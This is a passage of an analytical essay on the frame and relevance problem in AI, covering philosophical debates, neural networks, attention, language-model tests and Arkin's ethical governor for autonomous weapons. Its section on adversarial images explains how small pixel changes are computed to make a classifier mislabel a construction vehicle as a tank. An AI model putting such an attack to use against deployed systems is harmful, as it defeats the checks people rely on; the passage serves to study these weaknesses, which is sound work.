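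Wheeler argues the second horn of the dilemma a little too quickly. A rule that applies everywhere, such as looking first at nearby and moving objects, could do well if most of what matters happens to be close by. The rule has to be tested in each kind of environment, and it may fail badly in a new one. Fodor's rejoinder still holds as a demand for explanation, because although bounded rationality removes the need to guarantee that the robot has missed nothing, it does not explain why the things people miss are so often unimportant.

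### Fridgeons

Fodor had a separate objection to the law of inertia, which rests on the observation that most things stay as they are when something happens. He asked what counts as "most things", and invented a property to illustrate the difficulty. A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, and only then. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. If we count this property, flicking the switch changes an astronomical number of facts.

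Fodor's point is about justification, not logic. The law of inertia is reasonable only for a suitable choice of properties, and he wanted to know what principle makes "red" suitable and "fridgeon" unsuitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the effect of the switch on fridgeons is easy to represent concisely, since one axiom can cover all the particles.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about prediction in 1954. He called an object "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, but nobody concludes that emeralds will look blue afterwards. In both puzzles, a rule that looks sound gives absurd results when it is applied to the wrong properties.

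Gryz replies that there is no need for invented properties. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. We ignore it because it hardly ever matters to what we are doing. On this view, choosing the right properties is a case of judging what is relevant.

If Gryz is right, the fridgeon example adds no further obstacle for machines. But it shows that a designer already makes judgments of relevance when choosing the fluents, before the program runs.

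### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that telling a program what matters in each kind of situation only moves the problem, because the program must first recognise which situation it is in. A program told to attend to cups and their contents in a kitchen and to traffic in a street must still work out which of the two it is in.

Dreyfus's example, which Wheeler quotes at length, is a program given a picture with two dots in it. The program can take the dots for eyes only if it has already recognised a face. It can recognise the face only if it has separated features such as shape and hair from the shadows and highlights, and those features stand out as relevant only in a wider context, such as a domestic scene where faces are likely. It can recognise the scene as domestic only if it has treated the people in it, rather than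 the clouds, as significant. Each context depends on features that only a broader context can pick out, which Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts".

This claim no longer holds for faces. Ordinary cameras now detect them without first identifying the scene as domestic. They use software that learned from examples, which raises separate questions. The regress arises only if a program must always recognise a broader context before it can recognise a narrower one. If a few simple features can trigger recognition directly, the regress stops, though the program will occasionally make mistakes.

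Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank tried to supply such starting points with "frames" and "scripts", stored descriptions of typical situations. A program with a good stock of them attends to certain features automatically, treats the usual ones as present by default, and checks for departures from the pattern. Dennett grants that these programs do well when the world fits their stereotypes or varies from them in ways the designer anticipated. Otherwise, they typically cannot recover, and behave like insects following a fixed routine. The designer then adds a provision for that case, and does the same when the next one arises. Dennett describes the approach as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems a machine is likely to meet.

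### Robots that keep no picture of the world

Dreyfus thought the problem came from a mistaken picture of intelligence, in which a mind first takes in neutral data and then works out their significance. He held that people are always already in some familiar situation, and that practical skill, not a store of facts, makes them responsive to what matters in it. Gryz compares the problem to the phases of Venus, which puzzled followers of Ptolemy's astronomy but stopped being a mystery once astronomers put the sun at the centre.

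The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that come closer to this idea. They repeatedly sense their surroundings and react, rather than maintaining a detailed internal description, so they have no long list of sentences to update.

Wheeler uses Barbara Webb's robotic model of a cricket to explain how such a design can avoid the regress. A female cricket finds a mate by moving towards the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she only has to keep turning to that side. Two nerve cells connect her ears to her movements, and their activity dies away at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with a different rhythm doesn't move her. She never sorts sounds into relevant and irrelevant ones, because evolution has built that distinction into the mechanism.

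Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their environment and not to changes in what those features mean. Webb's robot cricket, similarly, would walk towards a loudspeaker playing the right rhythm.

Wheeler accepts much of this and divides the problem in two. The "intra-context" problem is how a machine can act appropriately within one kind of situation, and he thinks special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's may solve it. The "inter-context" problem is how a machine can adapt to new situations when nobody can say how many kinds there are. No collection of special-purpose mechanisms seems able to solve this second problem.

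Wheeler suggests that networks whose parts continually change one another's behaviour could solve the second problem. His example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network with simulated chemicals that spread through it and alter how its units respond. Researchers have evolved GasNets to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive". Steering towards a target is also much simpler than coping with an unfamiliar town.

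Dreyfus's own account has a similar gap. He says that familiarity with how things behave lets people step back and figure out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he does not explain how they do this. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, thinks Dreyfus was too quick to conclude against machines that use internal representations. The argument still has defenders, including Reynolds (2024), who in *Framing the Predictive Mind* uses it against the theory that the mind works by constantly predicting its sensory input, and finds some of the difficulties more acute there.

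### What people manage to do

Making a midnight snack takes more knowledge than it seems to. Dennett points out that he knows mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that opening the fridge will not cause a nuclear explosion. He never thinks about these things, but he would act differently if someone told him the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty. People respond to an enormous range of possible facts without checking for each one.

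The philosopher Sheldon Chow (2013) argues that "the frame problem" covers several problems, and that people solve only some of them. One is how to consider only a manageable amount of information. Rules of thumb can do this, but so could a rule to consider only the top three items on one's shopping list, which would not help with most tasks.

A harder problem is how a reasoner knows what is actually relevant. Chow thinks that people do not solve this problem and seldom try. A fact may be relevant to a question before anyone has discovered the connection, as the motion of falling objects was to the motion of the planets before Newton. A reasoner could be sure of missing nothing only by going through everything it knows. Scientists come closest to doing this, working in teams over many years, and they still get things wrong.

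In Chow's view, people do solve the problem of organising their knowledge so that they can find useful information when they need it. He compares this to looking for a Sherlock Holmes novel in a large bookcase. A simple search will find it quickly if the books are ordered by author or genre, but no method will do much better than luck if they are in no order. Rules of thumb work for people because their knowledge is well organised. Chow suggests, only tentatively, that it is organised as a network in which one idea activates others connected with it.

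This answers Fodor on one point, because if people never completely survey what is relevant, their success cannot show that minds do something computation cannot. But Chow also notes that when the stakes are high, people raise their standards and stop relying on whatever comes to mind. A machine that matched everyday human performance might therefore not be good enough to decide whether to kill someone.

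### Closed and open settings

These arguments cause little trouble in a closed setting. Dennett mentions Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, whose surroundings were so bare that its program could go through all the frame axioms. Chess is harder for a computer because the number of possible continuations is vast. But Fodor's first step is false of chess, since the weather never bears on the strength of a move, so the rest of his argument does not apply.

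People often agree to limit what counts as relevant, as they do in a puzzle. Dennett borrows an example from McCarthy, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and on hearing the official solution he objects that the boat might leak. He doesn't understand that a puzzle excludes such possibilities. At a real river, though, a sensible person would ask about bridges and leaks. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* draws the same contrast between chess, where putting a frame around the situation works well, and a robot that has to respond to every situation, for which there is no "frame of all frames".

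Fodor's first two steps hold in an open environment, and they support the claim that nobody can fix in advance which facts will matter to an attack. They do not show that a machine cannot work this out on arrival. The three robots fail because of the particular methods they use, and the replies to Fodor and Dreyfus leave open the possibility of better ones.

Human success shows that some physical system can do well in an open environment, though with mistakes. It does not show that a computer can, because nobody has explained how people do it, so engineers cannot copy the method. They might not need to copy it. Dennett's title, "Cognitive Wheels", refers to designs that work quite unlike anything in biology. Wheels are an excellent way to get about, although no large animal has them.

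## Whether machine learning avoids the problem

Unlike Dennett's robots, a neural network does not reason over stored sentences, and nobody writes down for it which facts matter. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that aims to explain intellectual abilities with such networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes them as simplified models of the brain, with many units and with weights that measure the strength of the connections between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a positive weight means that one unit excites another, and a negative weight means that one unit inhibits another.

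### How training settles what counts

A hypothetical network has a single unit that is meant to distinguish tanks from construction vehicles. It has one input for a gun barrel and one for green paint, each set to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to a fixed number, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

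The weights start out random. The training program shows the network a labelled picture, compares the network's answer with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this for thousands of pictures. Barrels keep turning up on tanks, so the weight on barrels grows. If green paint is equally common on both kinds of vehicle, some pictures push its weight up and others push it down, and it ends up near zero. The finished formula might be:

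z = 8 × barrel + 0 × paint − 4

Whatever its paint, a vehicle with a barrel gets z = 4, which means a 98 per cent probability of being a tank. A vehicle without one gets z = −4, or 2 per cent.

The network ignores paint because paint has a weight of zero, so it needs no axiom stating that paint is irrelevant. Unlike R2D1, it doesn't spend time listing the things it should ignore. It also cannot run out of time as R1D1 did, because it performs the same number of multiplications for every picture, however many pictures it has learned from.

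Real networks have millions or billions of weights in many layers, and their inputs are raw pixels rather than ready-made features such as barrels. Training forms the features as well, so designers make fewer of the judgments of relevance that choosing fluents requires, although they still choose the pictures and the labels.

### Attention

A robot that sometimes makes tea and sometimes cleans the cupboard can't rely on one fixed set of priorities, because what matters changes with the task. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, handle this with a calculation called attention, which works out how much weight to give each part of every new input.

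The network turns each item in its input, such as a word or a patch of an image, into a list of numbers called a key. It turns whatever it is working on at that moment into another list, called a query. To get an item's score, it multiplies the query by the item's key, number by number, and adds the products. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of an item = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all items

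Suppose the input contains a truck, a family and a clear sky. The keys and queries are invented, and the example leaves out a scaling step that real transformers use. The query is (1, 0.5) for "What vehicle is this?" and (0.5, 1) for "Who could be hurt?"

| Item | Key | Score for "What vehicle is this?" | Weight | Score for "Who could be hurt?" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 |
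| Family | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The network mixes information from the three items in these proportions and passes the mixture on. The keys are the same for both questions, but the family gets a much larger weight in the second. Training fixes how the network produces its keys and queries, and the weights then depend on the input.

Standard attention calculates a score for everything in the input, and the weight on the sky never reaches zero. Like R2D1, it processes each item before discounting most of them. This is practical because a score takes only some multiplications, which a computer can do for many items at once, whereas R2D1 had to deduce each implication.

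Attention also weakens Dreyfus's regress of contexts. Each layer of a transformer computes new keys and queries from the previous layer's output. Over several layers, a rough interpretation of the details can shape the interpretation of the whole scene, and vice versa, so the network does not have to determine the broader context first.

But attention can only divide weight among the items in the input. If a tracking system passes on only the truck's position, the family gets no weight. The weights always add up to 1, so they look much the same whether or not the most important fact is missing.

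### Do networks have the problem at all?

When neural networks were still tiny, the philosophers Horgan and Tienson (1994) suggested in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science* that networks might avoid the relevance problem. They proposed replacing classical cognitive science's operations on stored sentences with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how the whole state of a system changes over time. In a network, that state is the activity of all the units, and every active unit can influence what happens next, so no separate step searches stored sentences for the relevant ones. If this is right, the relevance problem comes from the way classical AI stores knowledge, and a network need not have it.

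Dreyfus found a similar idea in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Freeman's account, past experience gives the brain a repertoire of attractors, which are patterns that its activity tends to settle into. These attractors classify the possible responses to a situation. The meaning of a sound to an animal depends on which attractor the activity settles into, and the brain doesn't need to store a statement of that meaning.

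The opposing view is that networks have the problem too. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, concluded that it is "no less serious" for connectionism than for classical cognitive science. They approached the problem through intrinsic representations, whose own structure makes them behave like the things they represent. In a scale model of Dennett's room, for example, pulling the model wagon also moves the model bomb, so no axiom is needed. Networks looked promising because their representations are distributed, with many units together representing each thing, and similar things can have similar patterns. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such representations could hold and process large amounts of information with a complex structure, or that the models of the time would scale up to a realistic size.

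This was largely a doubt about engineering, and it is much less convincing now that language models work with long documents and computer programs, which have plenty of structure. But that does not prove Horgan and Tienson right, because a network that can encode a lot of information may still give weight to the wrong part of it.

Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, mainly defends the classical view. He argues that some relevance problems look threatening only if we exaggerate what people can do, and that others depend on an implausible idea of what the classical view commits us to. The rest are hard research questions for any satisfactory account of cognition, which would include accounts based on networks.

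I find no reason in these arguments to exempt networks, but learning does change the problem.

With machine learning, designers no longer have to write down what is relevant, and searching for it no longer takes too long. But the learned weights still have to pick out what matters in situations the training did not cover.

*Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025), a position paper, is more optimistic, claiming that AI systems can learn which factors are relevant by acting in an environment and continuing to learn from feedback. It proposes much the same remedy for the qualification problem: systems would learn the preconditions of actions by trial and error. This approach is reasonable where errors do little harm and are easy to see. A robot that drops a cup gets feedback immediately, but a weapon that kills a family it never detected gets none unless somebody investigates and supplies it.

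#### A global workspace

Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that the brain solves the frame problem through its overall organisation. In global workspace theory, many specialist processes run in parallel, and some of their results enter a shared workspace where all the other processes can use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each process does part of the work of determining relevance, and the workspace combines their relevant contributions in a series of states.

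This answers Fodor's worry about time, because no central process has to search everything the brain has stored. In the truck example, one specialist process might track the vehicle while another detects people, and the second could add information about the family to the workspace without being prompted by the first.

The proposal is less convincing on how the right result gets into the workspace. Many specialists will have something to contribute at any moment, and some mechanism has to favour the family over the clouds. Learning could supply that mechanism, but the mechanism would then depend on past experience, like any other learned weighting. So even if a language model contained a workspace, this would help explain how it combines information but wouldn't show that it selects the right information.

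### Misleading features and unfamiliar conditions

What a network treats as relevant depends on what happened to go together in its training data. Suppose that all the tanks in the training pictures stood on snow and all the construction vehicles on mud. Snow then predicts the label as well as a gun barrel does, and training might produce this formula:

z = 6 × snow + 2 × barrel − 4

| Picture | z | Probability of a tank |
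|---|---|---|
| Tank on snow | 4 | 98% |
| Construction vehicle on mud | −4 | 2% |
| Construction vehicle on snow | 2 | 88% |
| Tank on mud | −2 | 12% |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of picture, and the network gets all of them right. It would also score perfectly in a test with new pictures from the same two places. When snow falls on a building site, the network will mistake the construction vehicles for tanks, with a probability of 88 per cent. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

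A classifier can be wrong about an unfamiliar scene even when it assigns a high probability to "tank", because the probability reflects how strongly the features point to "tank", not how familiar the scene is. Designers can add a check that measures how far a picture differs from the training data, but they must decide which differences matter. A small white flag may make an attack unlawful, even though it changes far fewer pixels than evening light, which may be harmless.

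*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) calls the frame problem "inherently similar" to the problem of out-of-bound cases. The comparison suits the snow example, but either problem can occur without the other. Fog on a lens is a distribution shift that has little to do with relevance. A system that tracks only the truck will miss the family even when conditions closely resemble its training data.

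#### Adversarial images

An opponent can cause such errors deliberately. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which slight changes to images made networks classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. In another experiment, scientists used a low-cost projector, a camera and a computer to alter the light on a stop sign. People could hardly see the difference, but an AI system read the sign as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

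An attacker can find such changes with much the same calculation that training uses, by adjusting the picture instead of the weights. Suppose a picture consists of 100,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the network gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each number by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. A person would see these changes as irrelevant specks. Each adds only 0.0001 to z, but together they add 10. This moves a picture of a construction vehicle from z = −4 to z = 6, and raises the probability of "tank" from 2 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

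Amoroso and colleagues are mainly concerned that an enemy could exploit these weaknesses in perception, which is different from a system overlooking a relevant fact. They do not argue from the frame problem, but they come closer to the relevance problem when they warn that AI systems are brittle if the context changes in ways that fall outside a narrow set of assumptions.

It can also be hard to find out which features a network relied on. In one study that Amoroso and colleagues cite, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The system still classified it as a truck, but its explanation module now attributed this classification entirely to the cloudy sky.

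These results do not show how often a system built in 2026 would fail, because they are several years old and attackers usually tailor such images to a particular network. Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patches were available, because the weaknesses are inherent in deep learning. Partial defences exist. Designers can include altered images in the training data, which makes a network harder to fool with alterations of the same kind. They can also sometimes prove that very small changes to an image will not change the network's answer. Neither method covers everything an enemy might try, such as a new type of decoy.

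### Tests of language models

Language models learn from far more varied material than a network that only labels vehicles. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten things happening in the city, including a broken-down car, an apartment block that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. The model has to identify which of these affect the choice of a visitor's route to the library and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

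A second prompt concerns symbol grounding, the problem of how the symbols a machine manipulates get their meaning. It describes an unknown object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model has to invent a story with the kluben, say what inner traits it would have if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light.

Oka ran both prompts five times on each of twelve models, one of them in two versions, without giving worked examples. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. For the first prompt, these included selecting relevant information, adapting to changes and optimising the route. The table gives average scores out of 60 for the six best models.

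| Model | Frame problem | Symbol grounding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |

The remaining models were small, and none averaged more than 19 on the frame problem. Oka concludes that some closed models may be acquiring the capacities needed to give meaningful and stable responses to both problems.

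The scores are weak evidence for this. ChatGPT 4o graded all the answers, including its own, with the models' names removed, and no human checked the grades. Oka acknowledges that the grading needs comparison with human raters, and did no significance tests because there were only five answers per model. All the models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones.

The prompt also makes the task easier by listing ten facts, so the model only has to decide which to ignore. The hard part of the relevance problem is noticing a fact that nobody has listed. The prompt includes no map, so answers can't be checked against a correct route. ChatGPT 4o sometimes ignored the flashing windows and sometimes took them into account. The grader counted this inconsistency as a weakness, but the flashing could be a reflection or a fire, and a real guide might go and check which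 it was.

A written answer cannot show what a system would do, because a model may identify the unstable building as a hazard and still steer a robot past it. The model also has no time limit, so the test cannot reproduce R1D1's failure to act before the bomb exploded.

#### Choosing actions

In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose actions in a simulated household with about 450 objects and more than 14,000 relationships between them. They point out that most planning programs treat the labels "key" and "object1" alike, while a language model is likely to infer that a key could open a door or a chest.

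In their method, the model first writes a rough plan for a task such as microwaving salmon. At each step, the program splits the possible actions into lists of up to 100. The model picks the most promising action from each list and then chooses among its picks. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, completed an average of 69 per cent of its 50 attempts at each of ten tasks. Without the rough plan it completed 41 per cent, slightly below the 47 per cent of the best earlier system. Much of its success therefore depended on having an idea of the whole task.

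This is better evidence than a written answer, because the model had to find useful actions among hundreds of possible ones. But nothing the researchers left out of the simulation could affect the result. They had to program even the rule that a microwave heats whatever is inside it when switched on.

#### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test of adaptation. It places AI systems in small interactive environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

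A low score at release does not show that a machine can never work out for itself what matters in an unfamiliar setting. Even a high score would not show that it could do so in a town at war, because the test environments, though new to the system, are closed. Their designers decided everything that could affect the outcome. The system can also try an action to see what happens, which an attacker in a town often cannot do without killing someone.

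A system that learns what matters could still violate a limit, even one it represents correctly. Restrictions on where and when a weapon may attack therefore help only if the weapon stays within them.

None of these tests involved a weapon's sensors or an enemy trying to deceive them. The household and the ARC environments do not change to exploit a system's mistakes. An enemy who learns that a weapon associates snow with tanks can park tanks on mud, and the weapon's error rate on the test range will then be a poor guide to its error rate in battle.

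## Where the problem enters a targeting decision

One of the most detailed plans for keeping an autonomous weapon within the law relies more on written rules than on learning. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set it out in a 2009 book, and his laboratory built a prototype with US Army funding. The main component, the ethical governor, is software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that would carry it out. It blocks the attack unless coded legal and mission constraints allow it. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Department of Defense intended to use the design.

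### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could behave better than soldiers in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He argues that this improvement is reason enough to pursue them, because fewer civilians would die.

His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them, or by damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as the others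 to mistreat civilians.

A robot doesn't get angry or need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, but a commander can have a robot wait or move closer, and accept losing it if the figure turns out to be hostile. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine reports from more sources in the time available. He thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Scenario fulfilment may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working among soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might discourage such crimes.

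The survey covers attitudes and admitted misconduct, so it does not show how often soldiers attack the wrong people. Most of the failings it does record are failures of self-control or goodwill. A marine who kicks a civilian usually knows that the person is a civilian. Schieman (2024) makes a similar point in *LAWS and the Law*, that soldiers who break the laws of war are nearly always able to understand what those laws require. The relevance problem concerns failures to notice something, and a machine without anger may still make many of these.

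But a robot could be worse than soldiers at noticing things and still do better overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 engagements soldiers wrongly attack civilians 20 times out of fear or anger and five times because they overlooked something. A robot without fear or anger avoids the 20, so it makes fewer wrongful attacks overall if its oversights cause fewer than 25, five times the soldiers' number. To defeat Arkin's argument, a critic has to show that the robot's additional oversights would cause at least as many wrongful attacks as its lack of fear and anger prevents, or reject this way of counting. Sparrow (2016) rejects it in *Robots and respect*, arguing that it relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist morality, one that judges conduct by its results.

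Robots would probably not escape scenario fulfilment either. A program that accepts only certain kinds of evidence disregards everything else more thoroughly than a frightened crew would.

Arkin acknowledges that "daunting problems" remain, including putting the law into a form a machine can use and telling combatants from non-combatants better than people can. The summary of *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2014) leaves open how far robots without a full human moral sense can follow the law as well as soldiers do.

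### From evidence to permission

The governor works in two stages. It first turns information from the robot's sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into short assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission permits attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these assertions with a stored list of constraints.

Some constraints are prohibitions, which come mostly from the law of war. The governor keeps these in a permanent memory that nobody can change without two-key permission. Other constraints come from the mission's rules of engagement and oblige the robot to attack certain targets. One prohibition in the prototype applies whenever the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Arkin told Robohub that much of his laboratory's work used first-order predicate logic, the standard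 logic of "all" and "some", and that it did not have to be deep because so much was explicit.

The conditions for firing come to this:

λ ≥ τ and ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) and (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) and h ≤ L(n)

Here λ is the program's certainty that the target belongs to a given class, such as enemy vehicles, and τ is the minimum certainty required, which people set before the mission. No prohibition F may apply, and at least one obligation O must apply, so the robot never fires merely because the law allows it. The last condition compares h, the expected harm, with L(n), the most harm allowed in the mission for a target whose military necessity is n on a scale from 1 to 5. If any condition fails, the robot does not fire, and the governor reports which constraint stopped the attack so that the planning software or a person can try something else.

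All of this begins only after a person has authorised the use of force and accepted responsibility for it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate program, the responsibility advisor, for use before the mission.

To find h, the program starts with the most effective weapon on board. It goes through the positions from which it could release that weapon, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one that does the least harm. If even that is too much, it moves to a less effective weapon and starts again. If no weapon passes, there is no attack. The prototype used these made-up figures for an attack on a small convoy:

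| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of civilian casualties | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The drone's control software proposes an attack, and the governor vetoes it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Many people would agree with the veto, but the governor based it on the location alone. The same rule would not protect soldiers burying a comrade in an open field.

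### The convoy

In a second, harder simulation, the drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs and finds an enemy convoy in another kill zone. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The mission includes the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and no prohibition applies to the convoy itself. The governor rejects release positions from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both. The bomb may still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor permits the attack because the military necessity of the target allows limited civilian harm.

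The drone has to detect what is there, classify it, establish its legal status, estimate the civilian harm, weigh that harm against the military advantage, and check again as things change. Arkin supplies part of the answer at every step.

#### Detecting and classifying

Arkin gives the machine the positions of the convoy, the buildings and the taxi. This is reasonable for a hospital, which will be on a map. But the map will not show a clinic that moved into a school last week, or families sheltering under a bridge. The drone would have to look for them without any information suggesting they are there.

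Arkin also assumes that the drone has recognised the vehicles as an enemy convoy with enough certainty. This is mostly a problem of perception rather than relevance. Sparrow mentions the difficulty of telling a person with an assault rifle from one with a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from many angles, in different light, with a moving camera. Better sensors and more training data may largely solve this.

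#### Establishing legal status

Once the program has recognised an enemy convoy, it treats the convoy as a target under the rules of engagement. But it can recognise an object correctly and still be wrong about its status. Sparrow points out that men in some countries carry weapons as a matter of honour, that old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on, and that peacekeepers may be present in a war zone. He argues that whether someone is a combatant depends on context, often political context.

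The convoy's crews might have surrendered by radio an hour ago to a unit on another road. The governor has an instruction to treat people who have surrendered or are wounded as non-combatants and to notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. To follow this instruction, the machine would have to find the radio message among all the other traffic and recognise that it concerns these vehicles.

#### Estimating the harm

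The program draws circles around the point of impact and estimates the casualties and damage inside them. Arkin tells it that the apartment building is heavily populated. On its own, it would have to work out whether people are home at this hour and whether anything could carry the damage beyond the circles. If the convoy is carrying ammunition, the explosion might reach the hospital. Overlooking this would resemble the mistake of Dennett's first robot, which pulled out the wagon with the bomb still on it. The governor will avoid that mistake only if someone has added a rule about ammunition.

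#### Weighing harm against advantage

Before the flight, someone gives the targets a necessity score of 2, because nobody knows of any high-priority targets in the area. In the prototype's table, a score of 2 allows "low" civilian harm. The program looks up this limit and does not itself weigh necessity against civilian harm.

A judgment of proportionality depends on much more than this. Sparrow lists the advantage the attack would bring, other ways of attacking the target or achieving the objective, the consequences of not attacking now, and the weapons available. The governor compares weapons and release positions, but not times of attack. The taxi may be waiting for a passenger and leave in five minutes, but once the program has found a permissible attack, nothing makes it consider delaying it.

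The order of the search also settles a moral question, because the program stops at the first weapon that passes, in this case the bomb. A Hellfire missile would probably have spared the taxi, since its casualty radius is only 20 feet. One missile has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, so all four together have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, if their results are independent. A commander might or might not accept 59 per cent instead of 90 to avoid killing the people in the taxi, but the program never makes that comparison.

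#### Checking again

The governor recomputes its assertions every time the control software proposes an attack, so it avoids relying on old observations. If the convoy drives up to the hospital before the drone fires, the prohibition on harming hospitals will apply. But the governor recomputes only the kinds of assertion its designers chose. If a truck in the convoy picks up a family fleeing the fighting, the result of the check changes only if one of those assertions concerns passengers.

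#### What the scenario can support

Arkin's laboratory openly stated as a major assumption that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately, and it built the governor to act on that information. The simulation shows that a program can correctly apply coded rules to a description someone else has prepared. A defender could add, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* does, that the law places the duty of distinction mainly on the people who use a weapon, who can settle many of these questions before launch.

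The governor blocks an attack when the target's identity is uncertain, but a prohibition has no effect until the program has evidence that it applies. The governor therefore permits an attack on a vehicle that it has identified but has little other information about.

### Acting rashly or stalling

Klincewicz calls the governor's handling of relevance "a bit of magic". The governor applies its constraints to the lethal consequences of an attack, but nothing in the design explains how it works out which possible consequences are relevant. His argument runs roughly as follows:

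1. To apply its constraints, the governor must have the relevant consequences of the attack before it.
2. Without a solution to the relevance problem, it must either examine every possible consequence or act without doing so.
3. If it examines every consequence, it will sit idle, as Dennett's second and third robots did.
4. If it does not, it will act rashly, as the first robot did, and harm civilians or break the law in some other way.
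5. A weapon that has not solved the problem, at least approximately, therefore cannot fight ethically.

Soldiers, he adds, at least know when to stop thinking.

The prototype would not stall, because it checks a fixed list of constraints against a limited number of weapons and positions. If the dilemma applies to it at all, the danger is rashness. Stalling is a danger for a governor designed to derive the consequences for itself. If such a governor has 1,000 facts about the area and needs a hundredth of a second to examine each, it can examine them all in ten seconds. But facts often matter only in combination, as when a load of ammunition matters because there is a hospital nearby. Examining all 499,500 pairs of facts at the same speed would take about 83 minutes, and that leaves out combinations of three or more.

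#### A time limit

A designer can deal with stalling by blocking the attack if the governor has not finished within ten seconds. Civilians near the target are safe while the program runs and stay safe if it runs out of time, but the convoy gets away. The law does not require anyone to attack a lawful target, so a weapon that often holds its fire may be useless but still lawful.

People may die if a weapon holds fire while its program is still computing, for example when a missile is approaching a ship or the convoy is on its way to attack a village. A designer could make a ship's defences fire by default, which would be less dangerous at sea than in a town because there are fewer possible targets. For attacks like the one in Arkin's scenario, the claim that the weapon would stall loses most of its moral force if the default is not to fire.

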